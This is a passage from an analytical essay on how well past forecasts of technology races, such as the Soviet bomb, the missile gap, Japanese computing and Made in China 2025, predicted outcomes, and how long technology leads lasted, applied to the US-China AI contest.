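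In a 1948 memo to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955, but left the most probable date of the first one at mid-1953, five years away. The Soviets tested their first bomb about 14 months after the memo.

Analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in a paper written three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test and three days before Truman announced it (Burr, 2009, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months. That is roughly true of mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible, but its most probable date was wrong by almost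 four years.

Szilard, Bethe and Seitz came much closer, though partly by luck. Nuclear physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them capable of solving the physics. But Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles, since scarce uranium and ruined industry slowed the Soviet project most. Groves didn't account for Stalin's power to make a poor country put the bomb first and to strip factories from Eastern Europe to help build it. He also seems to have ignored what Soviet spies had taken from his own project, although he knew more about the spying than the other forecasters did.

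Gordin identifies another problem with the common forecast of "five years". Many people who gave it in 1945 were still giving it years later, and few specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. They weren't all forecasting the same thing, so their agreement was less reassuring than it looked.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The next famous estimate erred in the opposite direction. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets would probably have up to 10 prototype missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 within two or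 at most three years of that point.

The agencies had seen four launches from the new test range, two of which had carried the satellites. They reasoned that all four had probably used the same type of rocket, and that a country with such rockets would want a large force as soon as possible. One member, the intelligence deputy of the Joint Staff, doubted that a test programme for any specific ICBM had started.

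In Washington this fear was called the "missile gap". Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. By February 1960, when the intelligence agencies agreed on the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), they no longer believed the Soviets had a crash programme, but they still forecast a large missile force. The Air Force dissented and forecast more missiles for the later years. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, compares both forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

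| Launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

For mid-1961, less than a year and a half ahead, the joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

American analysts' main mistake was to expect the Soviets to deploy their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, in large numbers. The missile was powerful and reliable but a terrible weapon, because it was huge, needed enormous support facilities, and used super-cooled fuel that could not stay in it for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and move quickly to a smaller successor. The analysts saw that tests of the SS-6 were continuing, which was the best evidence they had, and wrongly took this as a sign that it would be widely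 deployed.

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. In June of that year, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in an internal paper. Two years later Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told the CIA that the gap was a hoax.

Some analysts had noticed that the expected signs of a large Soviet missile force were missing. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August it had counted only 15. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that a force of the predicted size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody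 could find any sign of them. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles must be somewhere else. This was not absurd, but it meant that a failure to find missiles could never count against the forecast.

In August 1960 the agencies published three projections for mid-1963 instead of one: 200, 400 and 700 missiles. They included 36 dissenting footnotes. All three projections were at least twice the real figure. Parkinson and Potter observe that the footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. The more accurate forecasts seem to have served those interests too. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, correctly put the Soviet force of mid-1961 at "a few".

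The first satellite to return usable photographs of the Soviet Union flew in August 1960. Within a year the pictures were good enough to identify launch sites, so in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. That estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented again, forecasting about 250. The actual number was 91. The same agencies thus made a good forecast almost two years ahead once they knew roughly how many missiles already existed.

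The agencies had also been right all along about medium-range missiles, of which the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within range of Europe. The Soviets did eventually build a larger ICBM force, which a later estimate, also from the Office of the Historian, put at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The agencies correctly saw that the Soviet Union wanted a large missile force, but they were wrong by several years about when it would have one.

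### Japan in computing and chips, 1982 to 2000

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The planners wanted machines that stored human expertise as facts and rules and used many processors in parallel to draw conclusions from them, at up to a billion logical steps a second. They hoped these computers would understand speech, translate between languages and give expert advice.

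The following year Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They warned that Japan could take over leadership in computing, and much of the world's economic power with it, unless Americans responded with a national effort. A study that the State Department commissioned in 1979 refers to earlier warnings that American makers of chips, computers and telecommunications equipment would soon face intense competition, particularly from Japan. That competition had already begun in memory chips, but for the new computers the only evidence was a plan and a budget.

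The project ended in the early 1990s with working parallel machines that hardly anyone wanted. Ordinary microprocessors had become so fast and cheap that there was little reason to buy special hardware for logic, and systems built from hand-written rules proved hard to extend and maintain. The American government had responded in 1983 with its own Strategic Computing programme, which also missed its main AI goals. Both governments had backed an approach to AI that stalled, so it is hard to argue that Japan lost because America responded.

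The wider fear of Japan lasted longer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Emerging technologies* (1990) compared the United States and Japan in 12 fields. The Council on Competitiveness, an American group of business, university and labour leaders, summarised the result as Japan ahead in five, level in one and behind in six. The two countries were nearly even, but officials at the department expected the U.S. position to worsen. According to the Materials Research Society's *Advanced Materials to be Market Leader by Year 2000* (1990), they thought the United States would "lose badly" to Japan in emerging materials during the 1990s if current trends continued. They also expected advanced materials to be by far the largest of the 12 markets, worth $150 billion in the United States in 2000, against $5 billion for artificial intelligence.

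Japan had in fact been gaining on the United States. *High-Technology Competitiveness* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that Japan's share of American patents rose from 4% in 1970 to 21% in 1989. American research spending was about five times Japan's in 1970 but well under three times by 1988. Japan had made some gains in most of the 11 industries examined. But the report also found that the United States still led in supercomputers and published about six times as many scientific articles as Japan. In several industries, the United States had lost the most ground in simpler products. The report warned that expert rankings depended on which experts were asked.

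The experts disagreed. In a 1986 Fortune survey, cited in the National Research Council's *Japan's Growing Technological Capability* (1992), specialists scored US research in computers, chips and factory automation at 9.9 out of 10 and Japan's at 7.3. Other specialists put Japan ahead in optoelectronics (devices such as lasers and optical fibres) by 9.5 to 7.8. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Described as Ahead in Key Technologies* (1991) reported that Japan's own Economic Planning Agency had reviewed 110 technologies and concluded that Japan still lagged significantly in many key areas, though it led in those with the most commercial potential. Officials in both countries either worried about being behind or found it useful to say they were.

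The American position had improved by the mid-1990s. *Information and Communication*, a White House review of trends from 1990 to 1994, rated the United States level or ahead in almost every information technology, except high-definition displays and high-resolution scanning. American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993, and by 2000 they dominated processors, operating systems and the internet. By then the biggest maker of memory chips was Samsung, from South Korea, a country that a comparison of America with Japan leaves out.

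The Commerce officials were partly right, since Japan remained very strong in materials and displays. Their larger problem was that their 12 fields did not include software or computer networks, which mattered more to the contest in the 1990s than superconductors did. Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 forecast similarly left out large language models.

The other problem was that the officials based their forecast on what would happen "if current trends continue", and they did not. Japan's property and stock markets collapsed in the early 1990s, and growth slowed for a decade. American policy may also have contributed to the forecast's failure. The government had negotiated a chip trade agreement with Japan in 1986 and funded a research consortium of American chipmakers from 1987. Economists still argue about how much either achieved, so it is possible that the warnings helped prevent what they predicted.

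### Soviet computing in the 1970s and 1980s

Most Western specialists of the 1970s and 1980s correctly judged that the Soviet Union was far behind in computing and would stay there. The specialists in Fortune's 1986 survey gave it 1.5 out of 10 for computers, chips and factory automation, compared with 4.4 for Western Europe. Those scores describe only the position at the time, but they fit the general expectation.

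The machines themselves give a better measure. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy the System/360, a family of large computers that the American company IBM had announced in 1964. Soviet-bloc factories began producing the copies in about 1972. IBM had already announced its next family in 1970, and the Soviet counterparts to that family followed in the late 1970s. The calendar lag was therefore seven or eight years both times, several times the threshold for "far behind".

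The specialists had good reasons to expect this to last. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the quantity they produced, which gave them little incentive to write good software or repair customers' machines. Western export controls made it harder to buy the best equipment, although Soviet agents obtained some of it. The Soviet Union also lacked a mass market to drive improvement. By the late 1980s it had perhaps a few hundred thousand personal computers, while Americans owned tens of millions. These causes were all visible to outsiders and unlikely to disappear quickly.

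This success deserves only some credit, because forecasting that a large, stable gap will last ten years is easier than forecasting a change of leader. It is also of little use for judging the present contest, because China's AI models lag by months rather than years.

### Made in China 2025

In May 2015, the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan covering ten industries, including robots, aircraft, electric cars and chips. Its best-known target was for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Like the 2017 AI plan, it set goals for officials, but many American and European politicians read it as a forecast of Chinese dominance.

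The forecasts were right about electric cars, and the plan was if anything too modest. An accompanying roadmap had a target of 3 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles a year from Chinese brands by 2025, which they passed in 2022 at the latest. About 11 million such cars were sold in China in 2024, most of them made by Chinese companies. Two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, made more than half of the world's electric car batteries that year.

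The outcome was different for chips. Foreign commentators usually applied the 70% target to them too, and China fell far short of it. China also remained behind in the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC began mass production of what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Analysts found comparable chips from SMIC, China's most advanced manufacturer, in 2022, and Huawei put them in a phone in 2023. That is a lag of four or five years, during which TSMC introduced two further generations.

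Aircraft fall somewhere in between. China's C919 airliner entered commercial service in 2023, but with engines from a French-American company.

The Chinese government subsidised all these industries heavily, so subsidies alone don't explain the difference. Electric cars were a young technology in 2015, and the established carmakers' main advantage, a century of experience with petrol engines, was of little use in building them. China also had a huge home market and a growing battery industry, and no foreign company controlled an essential component.

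Makers of the most advanced chips need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it ship any to China. Export controls explain only part of China's shortfall, because it had already missed its 2020 goal for chips by a wide margin before the broad American controls of October 2022. The industry also depends on thousands of specialised suppliers and on practical knowledge that engineers gain mostly by running factories, and China had much less of both.

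### The causes compared

In the two Cold War cases, secrecy led American analysts to expect the Soviet bomb too late and Soviet missiles too early. Where they lacked information about the bomb, they relied on the American timetable. For the missiles, they relied on Soviet boasts and the worst that the Soviets could plausibly do. A forecaster therefore can't correct for secrecy by always assuming that a rival is further ahead, or further behind, than it looks.

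Outsiders can learn more about Chinese AI than Americans could about Soviet missiles, because they can test open-weight models themselves. They can learn much less about unreleased models or chips in foreign data centres. Judging by the missile estimates, measuring current capabilities better would probably improve two-year forecasts more than better theory would, but it may not help much with ten-year forecasts.

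Extrapolation produced the worst errors when the trend was short. Four launches in 1957 led to a forecast of 500 missiles. The Commerce Department had a decade or more of Japanese progress to go on, but even with a longer record, a financial crash or a decision to skip a generation of missiles could not be predicted from past trends. Forecasts about frontier AI have a similar problem. The US and China have competed seriously in large language models only since late 2022, so a projection to 2036 extends about four years of data by ten more.

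Foreigners were tempted to treat Khrushchev's boast, the Fifth Generation project and Made in China 2025 as achievements rather than intentions. A funded plan is still decent evidence of where a government will try hard, as China did in both cars and chips, but it is poor evidence of whether the effort will work. That depended much more on the industry than on the plan.

A change in the dominant technology disrupted two of these contests. Personal computers and the internet helped the United States, the established leader, because they suited its strengths in software and start-ups. Batteries helped China, the challenger, and hurt the established carmakers. The possibility that AI developers will replace today's methods with something quite different before 2036 is a reason to be less sure of any forecast, but it doesn't obviously favour either country.

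Bottlenecks matter most for current predictions of an American lead, because those predictions depend on chips. A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet bomb project but did not stop it, while the obstacles in Soviet computing and Chinese advanced chips lasted at least a decade. Part of the reason seems to be that the Soviet Union needed only enough uranium for one bomb, and could use poor ore if Stalin committed enough labour to it. In computers and chips, the follower had to catch up with leaders who kept improving, and had to do so across many industries at once.

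Frontier AI looks more like computers than like the atomic bomb, which supports the prediction that export controls will keep China behind. However, China is years behind in making advanced chips and only months behind in AI models, so most of the lag in chips has not carried over to the models. The comparison with computers also does not hold if what matters is a fixed level of ability, such as reliably finding flaws in an enemy's software. China would then only need to reach that level, as the Soviet Union did with its bomb, even if American models were much better by then.

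## How accurate ten-year technology forecasts have been

Few studies have collected many old technology forecasts of ten years or more and scored them all by the same rule. The share of forecasts judged correct ranges from 14% to 76% across these studies. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in the studies' scoring rules rather than the forecasters.

### Forecasts of a date

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues studied about 300 forecasts that each gave a year for a technological event. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti give the success rates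 as 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Events came too early as often as too late, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have fixed them. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Carie Mullins, a co-author, extended this work in 2012 for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasters who extrapolated measured trends got the timing right more often than those who relied on opinion.

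*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) then tested only forecasts of ten years or more, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Her team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could verify 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 34% of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of the longer ones. The rate for technology was 37%. Success rates no longer fell steeply after ten years, but the rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts, three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one.

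Trend extrapolation again did best, with 48% against 16% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the research institute RAND, so the 16% may reflect that report more than expert opinion in general.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat random guessing, which by her calculation would succeed 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this, because it could only detect methods that were significantly worse than guessing. She treated every method not shown to be worse as better, including expert opinion, which had a success rate of 17% after she removed outliers.

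Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, raises a more basic objection to the study, which he had commissioned for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He thinks Mullins was wrong to treat every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Her team marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. He also finds her random-guess figure unconvincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

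At best, about a third of ten-year forecasts come true within three years of the predicted date. That figure comes from only 47 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

### Forecasts that a technology will exist

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher success rate. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. A forecast scored 1 if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a commercial product or a system in use by 2020.

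Forecasts about sensing, cyber operations and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar pattern in 100 forecasts that two futurists made in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half were good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI capabilities, since they also extend trends in computing.

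Kott and Perconti made the test easier in several ways. They dropped forecasts that were too vague to judge, and they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they admit is a serious gap. Under this rule, the American officials who left software out of their 1990 comparison with Japan would not have been marked down for the omission. The scientists also scored the forecasts in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due.

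The most important limitation here is that Kott and Perconti told the scientists to ignore which country had developed a technology. A prediction that American swarms of armed drones would destroy ground targets by 2020 would have received full marks even if only China had built such swarms.

A forecast is also much more likely to count as correct under the rule about existence than under the rule about dates, even when the forecaster knows the same amount. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a technology will arrive in ten years, and about two-thirds of such forecasts are within five years of the actual date. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 45% chance that the technology arrives within three years of the predicted date and a 98% chance that it exists 20 years from now.

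### Forecasts that give a probability

Counting how many forecasts came true ignores how confident each forecaster was. If forecasters give probabilities, a judge can also check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen.

The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each question and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

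Take three invented forecasters who answer the same ten questions. Two of the ten events happen.

| Forecaster | Probability for four events, of which two happen | Probability for the other six, of which none happen | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% each | 20% each | 0.160 |
| Ben | 50% each | 0% each | 0.100 |
| Carla | 90% each | 0% each | 0.164 |

Ann knows only the base rate, which is how often such events happen. She is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely than others. Ben is also calibrated, and he scores better because he can pick out the four events that were real possibilities. Carla picks out the same four but is so overconfident that she scores slightly worse than Ann. A well-informed person who is certain that one country will win the AI contest may be overconfident in the same way.

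Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) used this score in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* to assess forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the probability of changes to national borders, including secessions. The researchers compared experts on each subject with other well-educated forecasters, and both groups with a formula that gave every country the base rate for the period. The formula had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequencies, which nobody could have known beforehand.

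| Subject | Years ahead | Base-rate formula | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts tied with the formula at five years but beat it easily at ten and 25. They had given an average probability of 62% to countries that went nuclear within ten years and 4% to those that did not. On borders, both groups beat the formula, but the experts did no better than the non-experts. The researchers suggest that nuclear engineering gives experts firmer principles to work from than the politics of borders does.

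This is real but thin evidence that some people can forecast some political events ten years ahead. Only 47 people took part, 15 of them nuclear experts, and most spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

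The lead in AI changes much faster than borders do. In the same project's forecasts of up to five years, experts had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators, which seem closer to the AI contest. Muehlhauser checked the figures from those earlier results, which people sometimes cite as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years. He found that accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed.

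Forecasters can also give well-calibrated ranges. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested statistical models on past data from many countries, at horizons of up to 50 years. They checked whether ranges meant to contain the true value 68% of the time did so. For economic growth, inflation and labour productivity, several models came close to 68% in the typical country. But a range can be reliable because it is very wide, and a wide range may not show which of two closely matched countries will be ahead.

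### The error in a predicted lead

To predict a lead, a forecaster has to be right about the gap between two countries, and each country's progress is uncertain. In the earlier example of the invented countries Avonia and Brevia, a forecaster might predict at the start of 2027 that Avonia will build a certain AI system at the start of 2033 and Brevia at the start of 2035. The predicted lead would be 24 months, which is the threshold for "far behind".

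Avonia builds the system in mid-2034, 18 months later than forecast, and Brevia builds it in mid-2033, 18 months earlier than forecast. Both forecasts count as successes under the 30% rule, which allows errors of about 22 months for Avonia and 29 months for Brevia. But the forecasts had Avonia finishing first, and Brevia finishes 12 months ahead. The forecast of the lead was therefore wrong by 36 months, which is more than the predicted lead itself.

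Had both countries been 18 months late, the predicted lead would have been exactly right. What matters is whether the two errors move together. If the typical errors (standard deviations) in the two dates are *a* and *b*, and their correlation is *r*, the typical error in the lead is:

√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

If the typical error in each country's predicted date is 18 months and the two errors are uncorrelated, the typical error in the lead is about 25 months. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, Brevia has a 17% chance of finishing first, even though Avonia was predicted to lead by 24 months. With a correlation of 0.8, the typical error in the lead falls to 11 months and Brevia's chance falls to about 2%. A lead can therefore be easier to predict than either date if the same things speed up or delay both countries. Even then, Avonia has only a 50% chance of leading by at least 24 months,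 because 24 months was the middle of the forecast.

American and Chinese progress in AI is probably correlated to some extent, because the laboratories use similar methods and Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation. But this copying also tends to keep the gap small. With a predicted lead of six months and the same 11-month error, the follower still has about a 30% chance of finishing first. Export controls that cut the follower off might widen the expected gap, but they would probably also make the two countries' progress less correlated, and the size of the gap therefore harder to predict.

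The Soviet lag in computing was so large that specialists could have been wrong by several years and still named the right leader.

### Why so few forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser tried to measure how accurate long-range forecasts had been but could learn little from the old ones. Many were too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable." By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. Even precise forecasts can't be checked if nobody keeps collecting the data.

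Most of the forecasts also lacked probabilities, as did the dozen predictions about the AI race. It is often impossible to tell whether a correct forecast was difficult, because nobody recorded what a simple extrapolation or an educated layperson would have predicted at the time. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, since even the people who ran the best-known exercises apparently never checked their results.

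Forecasting tournaments solve most of these problems, but usually over much shorter periods. Most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of Muehlhauser's essay, reports, however, that the project's best forecasters were roughly as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were at 125 days. A former prediction-market trader in the discussion objected that there is no general answer to how feasible long-range forecasting is, because predictability depends entirely on the subject.

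None of the main studies here was designed to score forecasts of which country would lead in a technology, so their success rates apply only loosely to the AI contest. Neither the 34% for ten-year forecasts nor the 0.76 for military technology is the chance that a prediction of an American or Chinese lead is right. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people might also be able to forecast rankings of countries by economic output, another slow-moving subject, 25 years ahead, but they tested only forecasts about nuclear weapons, borders and nuclear war. For a direct test, researchers would need to have asked people ten years ago for the probability that each country would now lead in each of, say, 50 technologies, with a way to measure the lead in each.

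## How long past technology leads lasted and what they brought

Past technology leads are a check on AI predictions, even if nobody predicted those leads. If rivals usually caught up within a year or two, anyone predicting a long AI lead needs to explain why AI would be different. The same applies to predictions of a decisive lead if long leads rarely gave the leader much power.

### The superpower races

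In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted during the Cold War for their military value or prestige. He gives the year each country first had each technology and estimates how many months the second superpower took to match the first.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 | 1964 |
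| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 or 1955 | 36 | 1967 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 | 1970 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 | 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 | 1971 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 | 2007 |

The median of the six lags is 20 months, slightly below the 24 months that count here as "far behind". But three of the lags lasted a few months, and the other three lasted between three and five years.

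Bostrom compared these lags with the time AI might need to get from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will make the transition at the same time, and none is likely to get an overwhelming lead.

The median depends heavily on definitions. The 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb is measured to a Soviet test in 1955, but the Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953. If that test counts, the lag is nine months and the median of the six lags falls to 6.5 months. For intercontinental missiles, Bostrom counts deployed weapons. If tests counted instead, the Soviet Union would be the leader, because it tested one first.

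A bigger problem is that Bostrom chose races that both superpowers entered and finished, which leaves out any lead so long that the follower gave up. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. Adding that race, with a lag of 57 years so far, would raise the median to 36 months.

The length of a lead depends even more on which countries are compared. China reached the same six milestones 12 to 42 years after the first country, with a median lag of 17 years. China was much poorer than either superpower and started late, so the lags between the superpowers are a better guide to the present contest. But counting only the nearest rival makes leads look shorter than they were over other countries.

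Bostrom suspects that mathematical inventions resemble AI more closely than rockets do, because they need no new factories. One example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers discovered two of its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. They lost their lead after a few years because academics had the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1978.

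### Why some leads last for decades

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex since the late 19th century, and that this has made them harder to copy, even though globalisation and better communications have helped imitators. They dispute the view of many international relations scholars that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy finished technology and skip most of the cost of inventing it.

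Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship of 1906, made older battleships obsolete, but Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in about 2017, but they conclude that China was still struggling to match American performance.

Complexity makes modern weapons hard to copy because so many parts have to work together. If a hypothetical machine has 1,000 essential parts and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole machine works only 37% of the time. Raising each part's reliability to 99.99% raises the machine's to 90%. A follower can therefore copy every part almost perfectly and still build a machine that usually fails. Jet engines leave especially little room for error. The Gillis point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019)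 that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

Much of the knowledge needed to reach this standard is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A spy can steal the drawings of a turbine blade, but not the experience engineers gained by casting thousands of defective ones. The maker also needs suppliers with the same kind of experience in alloys, bearings and software.

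In the 1980s, China began developing a fighter engine comparable to American engines of the 1970s, but its air force did not use it widely until about 2010. China lagged by more than 30 years even though it could buy Russian engines to study and had strong reasons to hurry. By the early 2020s it was fitting its own engines to the J-20 fighter, so the American lead was not permanent.

ASML's machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography are even harder to copy. A laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start mass production with EUV until about 2019. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated lithography, never brought a rival machine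 to market. Chinese engineers are working on one, but as far as outsiders know, no factory yet sells chips made with it. This lead also belongs to a group of allied countries rather than to the United States alone.

In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview with Gady (2019), the Gillis argued from their work that espionage would not take China to the top in military technology. In The Washington Post, they told readers to worry less about warnings like that of Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, who feared "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

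But complexity may not be the whole explanation. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points to legal barriers such as export controls and intellectual property law, which also slow followers down. Governments would hardly need treaties to stop advanced weapons from spreading if nobody could copy them. The two cases also differ in how developed the follower was. Germany in 1906 was about as advanced an industrial country as Britain, whereas China was far poorer than the United States when it began work on stealth fighters. A richer China may catch up faster in the next technology than it did in jet engines.

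### Which parts of AI are easy to copy

AI models are much easier to copy than jet engines. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run as many exact copies as the available chips allow, without having to learn how to build more, as they would with a stolen engine. Bostrom noted that a thief could carry an AI away on a portable memory device. Followers often don't need to steal anything, because they can use open-weight models or distillation.

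The people who build models also move easily between employers and take their tacit knowledge with them. Researchers have published many of the basic methods, so a laboratory can make a lot of progress without hiring from the leader. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) reports that DeepSeek employs only Chinese researchers, many of whom have never worked or studied at a university abroad.

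Small faults also matter less in AI models than in engines. A failure rate of one in a thousand is excellent for a model answering questions but disastrous for an engine in flight. A slightly worse Chinese model can therefore still do most of the same work as an American one, which was not true of the copied fighter engines.

Followers face some barriers to copying the leader in AI. Laboratories publish less than they used to, and keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months takes practical skill. Stealing a model also doesn't show the thief how to build the next one. Copying may therefore help a follower stay close behind the leader but not overtake it.

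Chipmaking has all the features that made leads in jet engines last, so an American-led advantage in making advanced chips could easily continue beyond 2036. A lead in AI models has much less protection of its own and would probably last that long only if the shortage of chips held Chinese developers back.

### Computers and weather forecasts

Yang studied an earlier contest that depended heavily on computing power. In 1950 a team that included the mathematician John von Neumann produced the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, an American army machine. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so it was of no practical use. National weather services then competed to get faster machines and make useful daily forecasts.

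| Country | First computer dedicated to forecasting | Operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

The United States had the ENIAC result and IBM, but Sweden was the first to put computer weather forecasting to practical use. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading Swedish-American meteorologist, had moved back to Stockholm and invited colleagues from around the world. In September 1954 his group used Sweden's BESK, briefly the fastest computer in the world, to forecast winds for a military exercise of 45,000 troops. But Sweden's civilian weather service did not adopt computer forecasting until 1961, so the United States was first if only civilian forecasts count.

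American forecasters then pulled ahead with much better computers. The computer that the British Met Office bought in 1959 was about a fortieth as fast as the one American forecasters had acquired the year before. In 1968 the Americans had about ten times the computing speed of Japanese forecasters.

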